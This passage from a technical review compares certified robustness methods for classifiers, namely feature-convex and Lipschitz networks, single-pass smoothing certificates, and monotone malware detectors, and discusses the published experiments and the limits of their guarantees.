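Swapping which digit was the sensitive class made little difference to the median radius for most pairs, even though a convex score can curve in only one direction. The clearest exceptions were 1 with 9 and 4 with 8. When the application determines which class to protect, a designer may therefore lose little robustness, at least on images this simple. On cats and dogs, the choice of sensitive class mattered until the absolute-value features were added.

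Pfrommer and colleagues used the two-stage malware system described earlier, which had an overall accuracy of 96.5%, to compare malware families. They plotted the radii of four common families and found clear differences. Families with large radii in one norm tended to have large radii in the others. The researchers interpret large radii as a sign that a family lies far from the files that stand in for clean programs.

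### How much the comparison proves

Malimg contains no clean programs, which licences generally prevent researchers from distributing. Recognizing one malware family among 25 is a different problem from recognizing malware, and possibly an easier one, since files in a family often share much of their code. The results therefore show that the certificate scales to inputs with 262,144 numbers, but not how well a convex score separates malware from ordinary software.

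The comparison with α,β-CROWN is also hard to interpret. The verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Pfrommer and colleagues ran it on a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units and stopped it after 30 seconds. On CIFAR-10, this network had about 600,000 weights, compared with roughly 37,000 in the convex network, but it had no convolutions, which help greatly with photographs. It was also trained against ℓ∞ attacks, even where the test was in ℓ1. α,β-CROWN nearly matched the feature-convex radii under these conditions, and it might have beaten them with a network trained for ℓ1.

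All the tasks had two classes, and all but Malimg used small images. With about 500 sensitive inputs per test, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small gaps between methods mean little. The experiments did not measure exact radii, so a method with smaller certified radii may have larger exact ones.

### Lipschitz networks with billions of weights

Lipschitz networks have become much larger since 2023. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one and two billion weights whose ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. Earlier networks of this type, including those with Cayley layers, computed their orthogonal matrices from other parameters throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them along paths that keep them orthogonal. It replaces convolutions with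 a step that shifts some channels of the image by one pixel, which mixes information from neighbouring pixels without changing any lengths. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

The lead of the top class over the runner-up, divided by √2, is then a certified ℓ2 radius. It takes one forward pass and protects every class. The best results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, came from the network with two billion weights. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version for each radius:

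| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The previous best Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1. Much of the progress comes from using larger networks. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at that radius from 22.9% to 30.0%.

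The Cayley networks used as a baseline in 2023 are no longer the strongest of their kind. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, a large Cayley network had a certified accuracy of 61.4% at radius 0.14, while a LipNeXt model with 256 million weights reached 73.2%. With more weights and millions of synthetic training images, LipNeXt reached 81.7%.

Brau and colleagues raise a concern about these guarantees. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, so whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 depends on rounding throughout the process, not only in the final certificate.

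As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared feature-convex classifiers directly with LipNeXt or other recent systems. The published figures aren't comparable, because LipNeXt's certificates cover all of its classes, while those in the 2023 experiments covered one of two. The convex score has no speed advantage over a Lipschitz network, as the MNIST times already suggested. Its ℓ1 radii might still be an advantage, because LipNeXt certifies only ℓ2 distance, and an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ1 radius of only 1, which is the full range of a single colour value in one pixel.

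The two approaches could also be combined by placing an ICNN on top of LipNeXt's layers before the last one. Those layers form a feature map with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the result would be a feature-convex classifier. Training it and an ordinary LipNeXt on the same two-class task would show whether convexity improves a strong Lipschitz network.

### Smoothing certificates from a single pass

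*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the computation smoothing requires by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote over noisy copies. The method first runs the full vote on every training image and uses the resulting shares as the surrogate's targets. It then measures, on separate data, how far the surrogate tends to overestimate the winning share, and a safety deduction e is chosen accordingly. For a new image with predicted share q, the certified radius is σN⁻¹(q − e), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is again the standard normal distribution function.

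One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 noisy evaluations. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate certified 70.3% of test images as correct with a radius above zero, compared with 70.9% for ordinary smoothing. Across four datasets, the difference was at most 0.84 percentage points. Preparing the surrogate takes so much computation that it reduces the total only after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

These certificates are weaker than they look. In the main comparison, both methods used a confidence level of only 75%, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues had required 99.9% confidence from smoothing. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Finally, it covers only the vote, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer. If an attacker alters an image within the certified radius, the vote would still favour the original class, but the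 surrogate might not.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly deal with altered inputs. Their method approves or rejects each answer with a test that takes little compute and needs one noisy copy of the input. They calibrate the test so that, on average, an attack changes the answer and gets the changed answer approved for at most a chosen share of inputs, such as 5%.

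They tried this on ImageNet with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14:

| Method | Answers certified or approved | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The cheap test itself takes one pass, but the system still needs a vote over 50 copies to choose the answer.

A guarantee that holds on average is poorly suited to a rare sensitive class. In the earlier example of a million files with 1,000 pieces of malware, an allowance of 5% covers 50,000 files, so the guarantee would hold even if every malware file went undetected. Calibrating on malware alone would apply the 5% to malware files only, but the guarantee would then depend on future malware resembling the sample, which malware authors have a strong incentive to prevent. The feature-convex certificate doesn't depend on this resemblance,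 because it follows from the network's weights and holds for each input separately.

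## Whether distance describes a real attack, and monotone scores as an alternative

A certified radius covers every change smaller than the radius and none larger. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that guarantees for small changes do not fit malware detection, because malware authors can often make large changes with little effort.

### The objection to small changes

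Limiting the size of the change makes sense when the attacker also has to deceive a person. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a spam message that pretends to come from a bank. The spammer alters the bank's logo so that the filter no longer recognizes it, but the change must be small enough that the customer still does.

A malware author needs a program that still steals passwords or encrypts disks, and many large changes to the file preserve that. For example, off-the-shelf tools can add whole sections of unused data. People rarely look at the file's bytes, so these changes don't have to be hard to see.

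Pfrommer and colleagues concede much of this. They call the byte interpretation of their Malimg radii "primarily illustrative", because reordering unrelated instructions can produce a file that is far from the original in any of the norms. For instance, swapping two 500-byte blocks can change 1,000 bytes without changing what the program does. The edit distance that *RS-Del* uses may also be 1,000 for this swap.

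These premises show that a certificate cannot stop an attacker who is willing to make large changes, but not that small attacks are rare. Gimenez and colleagues themselves describe the attacks in their experiments as very effective even with minimal modifications, and a certificate would rule out the smallest of them.

A ball around a file also contains many inputs that are not working programs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) points out that, for software, there is no clear way to turn a list of features back into a real file. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) takes from that paper the conditions that a realistic attack must preserve the program's behaviour, look plausible and survive preprocessing.

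In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked lists of PDF features directly, and their detectors withstood the attack on an average of 0.62% of files. When they converted the altered lists back into real PDFs, the average rose to 94.25%, because the attack had often broken the file. A norm ball can therefore leave out attacks that work and include many that fail.

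### The case for distance

A distance guarantee holds even if an attacker overwrites, deletes or replaces parts of the file, as long as the total change is small enough. Pfrommer and colleagues contrast this with earlier defences that consider only additions, such as harmless words appended to spam.

A distance certificate also needs no list of permitted edits, so it already covers future methods of disguising malware whenever the changes they make stay within the radius. A guarantee based on a list does not cover edits missing from that list.

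### Scores that never fall

The main alternative limits the direction of a change instead of its size. A score g is monotone if g(z′) ≥ g(z) whenever every entry of z′ is at least as large as the corresponding entry of z. If none of the attacker's possible edits lowers any feature, then no combination of them, however large, can turn a class 1 answer into class 2.

To prove this, let the attacker turn a program P₀ into Pₙ through n edits, with P₁, P₂ and so on in between. No edit lowers a feature, so

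φ(P₀) ≤ φ(P₁) ≤ … ≤ φ(Pₙ)

in every entry. The score is monotone, so m(Pₙ) ≥ m(P₀) > 0. The proof places no limit on n or on the size of any edit.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector on this principle. They examined which way an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of features, and kept eight categories at least in part. Imported functions qualify because adding an unused import is easy, while removing a needed one may break the program. A feature that attackers can only lower qualifies once it is reversed. For example, Microsoft's signature is easy to remove from a file but hard to obtain, so the feature becomes "not signed by Microsoft". They dropped features that attackers can easily change either way, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

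The guarantee reduced detection. On executables collected between 2011 and 2014, an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. Some of that loss comes from the dropped features and some from the monotone constraint. Incer and colleagues recovered most of it by combining two detectors and flagging a file if either one did. One such pair caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Its monotone detector alone caught 56% of the malware, and the attacker could not evade those detections with the permitted edits.

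Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018, alongside ordinary ones. The monotone models detected less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one of them blocked malware that every other model missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Attackers had obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, so these models ignore digital signatures. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to logs of a running program, so each new line can raise but not lower the estimated probability of malware.

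### One file under both guarantees

Take a file with two features. It imports x₁ = 3 suspicious functions and contains x₂ = 1 string typical of harmless programs.

A convex detector might use the margin

m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1,

which is linear and therefore convex. At (3, 1) the margin is 4 and the slope is (2, −1), so the certified ℓ1 radius is 4/2 = 2. Any single addition or removal leaves the file in class 1. Adding four harmless strings brings the margin to zero, and the file escapes.

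A monotone detector might have margin 1 if x₁ ≥ 3 and −1 otherwise. Decision trees produce steps like this. The attacker can add a million strings without effect, but can escape detection by removing one suspicious import. The tangent-plane formula does not apply because a step is not convex.

| | Convex score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The total change is shorter than the radius | No edit lowers a feature |
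| Guarantee at (3, 1) | Any one addition or removal | Any number of additions |
| Attack that succeeds | Add four harmless strings | Remove one suspicious import |
| Restriction on the score | The class 2 region in feature space is convex | Harmless content cannot lower the score |

A monotone score can separate a finite set of sensitive examples from a finite set of harmless ones if and only if no sensitive example has all its features less than or equal to those of a harmless one. If one does, the harmless example must score at least as high. If none does, we can separate the sets by putting an input in class 1 when all its features are at least as large as those of some sensitive example.

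A monotone score can separate harmless examples at (2, 0) and (0, 2) from a sensitive one at (1, 1), but a convex score cannot, because (1, 1) is the midpoint of the harmless examples. In the earlier example, with sensitive inputs at −1 and 1 and a harmless one at 0, only a convex score, of the two, can separate them.

A score can also be both convex and monotone. An ICNN has this property if the matrices Cₖ, like the Aₖ, contain no negative weights. Every subgradient s then has only nonnegative entries, since a negative entry would make the score rise when a feature falls. Split a change δ in the features into its increases δ⁺ and its decreases δ⁻, both written as nonnegative numbers. The tangent plane gives

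m(z + δ) ≥ m(z) + s·δ⁺ − s·δ⁻ ≥ m(z) − ‖s‖\*‖δ⁻‖.

Only decreases count towards the radius. With the margin 2x₁ − 2, for example, the attacker can add anything to the file at (3, 1) and remove one import without changing the answer from class 1. In return, the designer can't use harmless strings as evidence and must also accept a convex class 2 region.

### PDF malware that moves its exploit

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on PDF malware. A PDF file is a tree of objects, and they measured distance by the number of top-level branches an attacker changes, out of 42. They trained an ordinary neural network to withstand any insertion in one branch or any deletion from one branch, and checked it with bounds on the network's output. For comparison, they trained monotone decision trees. The table shows the share of malicious test files for which they could prove that detection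 survives:

| Permitted change | Distance-trained network | 100 monotone trees |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from one branch | 99.7% | 7.7% |
| Deletion from two branches | 85.3% | 0% |
| Insertion in one branch | 91.9% | 99.0% |
| Insertion in all 42 branches | 0% | 99.0% |

They then designed an attack for each detector, without limiting the number of changes. The attack on the monotone trees moved the malicious code to another place in the file where it would still run, which removed some features and added others. It evaded the trees on every file, changing at most ten features in each.

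The distance-trained network also failed on every file eventually, but each evasion took at least 263 feature changes. That number exaggerates the difference in effort, since one edit to a PDF can change many features. Evading the network took about 3.7 times as many edits. A guarantee for small changes thus made larger attacks harder too, which the objection does not take into account.

A third detector, trained against insertions of any size and small deletions, did best against the attack, which had still failed on 44% of the files after three weeks. The detector's false positive rate was 1.89%, compared with 0.56% for the distance-trained network.

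### Forty features, and features learned from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 Windows program features that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. A monotone classifier on these features is a certified detector by the proof above. The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, for example because they rent the malware from its author. The author, who has the source code, could rewrite the program to import fewer functions.

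They tested the detectors with eight automated attacks on 200 malware files that each detector had caught, allowing 60 seconds per attack. For comparison, they used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. The area under the ROC curve is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

| Features | Detector | Area under the curve | Files that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
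| 40 chosen | Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

On the 40 features, the monotone constraint lowered the area by 16 to 21 percentage points. The ordinary network withstood the same attacks without the constraint, so the choice of features probably accounts for most of the robustness in this test. The constraint adds a proof that covers untested attacks. Gimenez and colleagues consider an ordinary random forest on these features the best compromise, at 94.6% and 98.5%, although it has no certificate.

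On EMBER, the monotone network has no guarantee because some features can decrease. For example, a byte's share in a histogram of byte frequencies falls when an attacker adds text made of other bytes.

ERDALT, their second method, tries to learn features that attacks do not decrease. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, but their sum stays the same, so a detector can safely use the sum. ERDALT places a linear layer L before a monotone network and trains on examples of attacks. If an attack changes the features by δ, training penalizes L whenever L(δ) has a negative entry.

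If an attacker combines edits with changes δ₁, …, δₙ, linearity gives

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

When every term is nonnegative, the monotone network's score cannot fall. This would prove robustness if the training examples included every possible change and L satisfied the condition on all of them. With 1,033 examples, ERDALT is only empirically robust, as Gimenez and colleagues say. In the test, 4% of the files evaded it.

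Gimenez and colleagues got better results from the same examples with a simpler method. They discarded every feature that any example lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. The forest reached an area of 95.2%, and no attack succeeded against it.

### Whether every robust detector is monotone

Gimenez and colleagues also claim a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone function of suitably processed features. They define robustness for one threshold, requiring that if a program is in class 1, so is every program the attacker can make from it. Their proof assumes the stronger condition that no permitted edit lowers the score.

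For example, suppose the only permitted edit lowers a program's margin from 5 to 3. Both versions are in class 1, so the detector is robust by the definition. But if this edit never lowered the processed features, a monotone function of them could not fall from 5 to 3. The score therefore can't be such a function, and the claim is false for it.

A robust detector can be given a monotone score by replacing its score with its yes/no answer. Let y(P) be 1 if the detector puts P in class 1 and 0 otherwise. Robustness means exactly that y never falls under a permitted edit. We can therefore use y as both the only feature and the score. This score is monotone in the feature, and every decision is the same as before.

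The repaired claim is true but helps little with learning. Its only feature is the output of a finished robust detector, so anyone who can compute that feature no longer needs to train anything. The claim does not imply that a monotone network on the 40 features, or on any other features known in advance, can match the best robust detector.

The stronger property matters if the operator wants to move the threshold. A detector is robust at every value of τ exactly when no permitted edit lowers its score. If an edit lowers the margin from 5 to 3, reducing τ by 4 makes that edit a successful attack.

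### A monotone detector for Android apps

The most recent monotone detector loses much less accuracy than its predecessors. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) developed MalSets, a detector that represents Android apps as sets of strings such as permissions and function names. Earlier detectors could use only strings from a fixed list. In the paper's data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not occurred in the training year.

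MalSets computes its score in three steps:

1. A general text encoder and a small network turn each string s into 200 nonnegative numbers h₁(s), …, h₂₀₀(s).
2. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value among all the app's strings.
3. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with nonnegative weights.

The score is a maximum over the strings, so adding a string cannot lower it. The encoder and the small network need no monotone constraint because each string passes through them separately. This is a multiple-instance learning setting, in which one suspicious item makes the whole collection suspicious.

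Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 new labels, and tested them on 30 months of data up to December 2024. Five attacks transplanted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. The researchers report the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are real.

| Detector | F1 without attacks | Evaded by the strongest attack |
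|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, since all five attacks only add content, so the F1 scores are more informative. The constraint lowered the F1 score by a fifth here, whereas forcing all the weights of an ordinary network to be nonnegative lowered it by almost two thirds. When the attacked apps were also added to the monthly training data, the unconstrained version fell to between 30.3% and 36.7%, depending on the strength of the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

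Taking maxima seems to matter more for the F1 score than the text encoder does, since a monotone version with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no encoder reached 40.5%. Reading every string also helps with a basic limit of monotone scores, which cannot score malware higher than a harmless app that has all the same features. This limit affected 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% with all strings.

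Herzog and colleagues leave attacks that remove malicious features as an open problem. The design of MalSets does allow a guarantee against a limited number of removals. Suppose the attacker removes at most k strings and adds any number. Each maximum can then fall no further than the (k + 1)th largest value at that position in the original app, or zero if the app has too few strings. If wⱼ are the weights, b is the constant term including τ, and vⱼ are these lower values, the new margin is at least

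b + w₁v₁ + … + w₂₀₀v₂₀₀.

If this number is positive, the app stays in class 1. Renaming a string counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee also covers up to k renamed strings. How many malicious apps would qualify depends on how often several strings carry the same evidence, which Herzog and colleagues did not measure.
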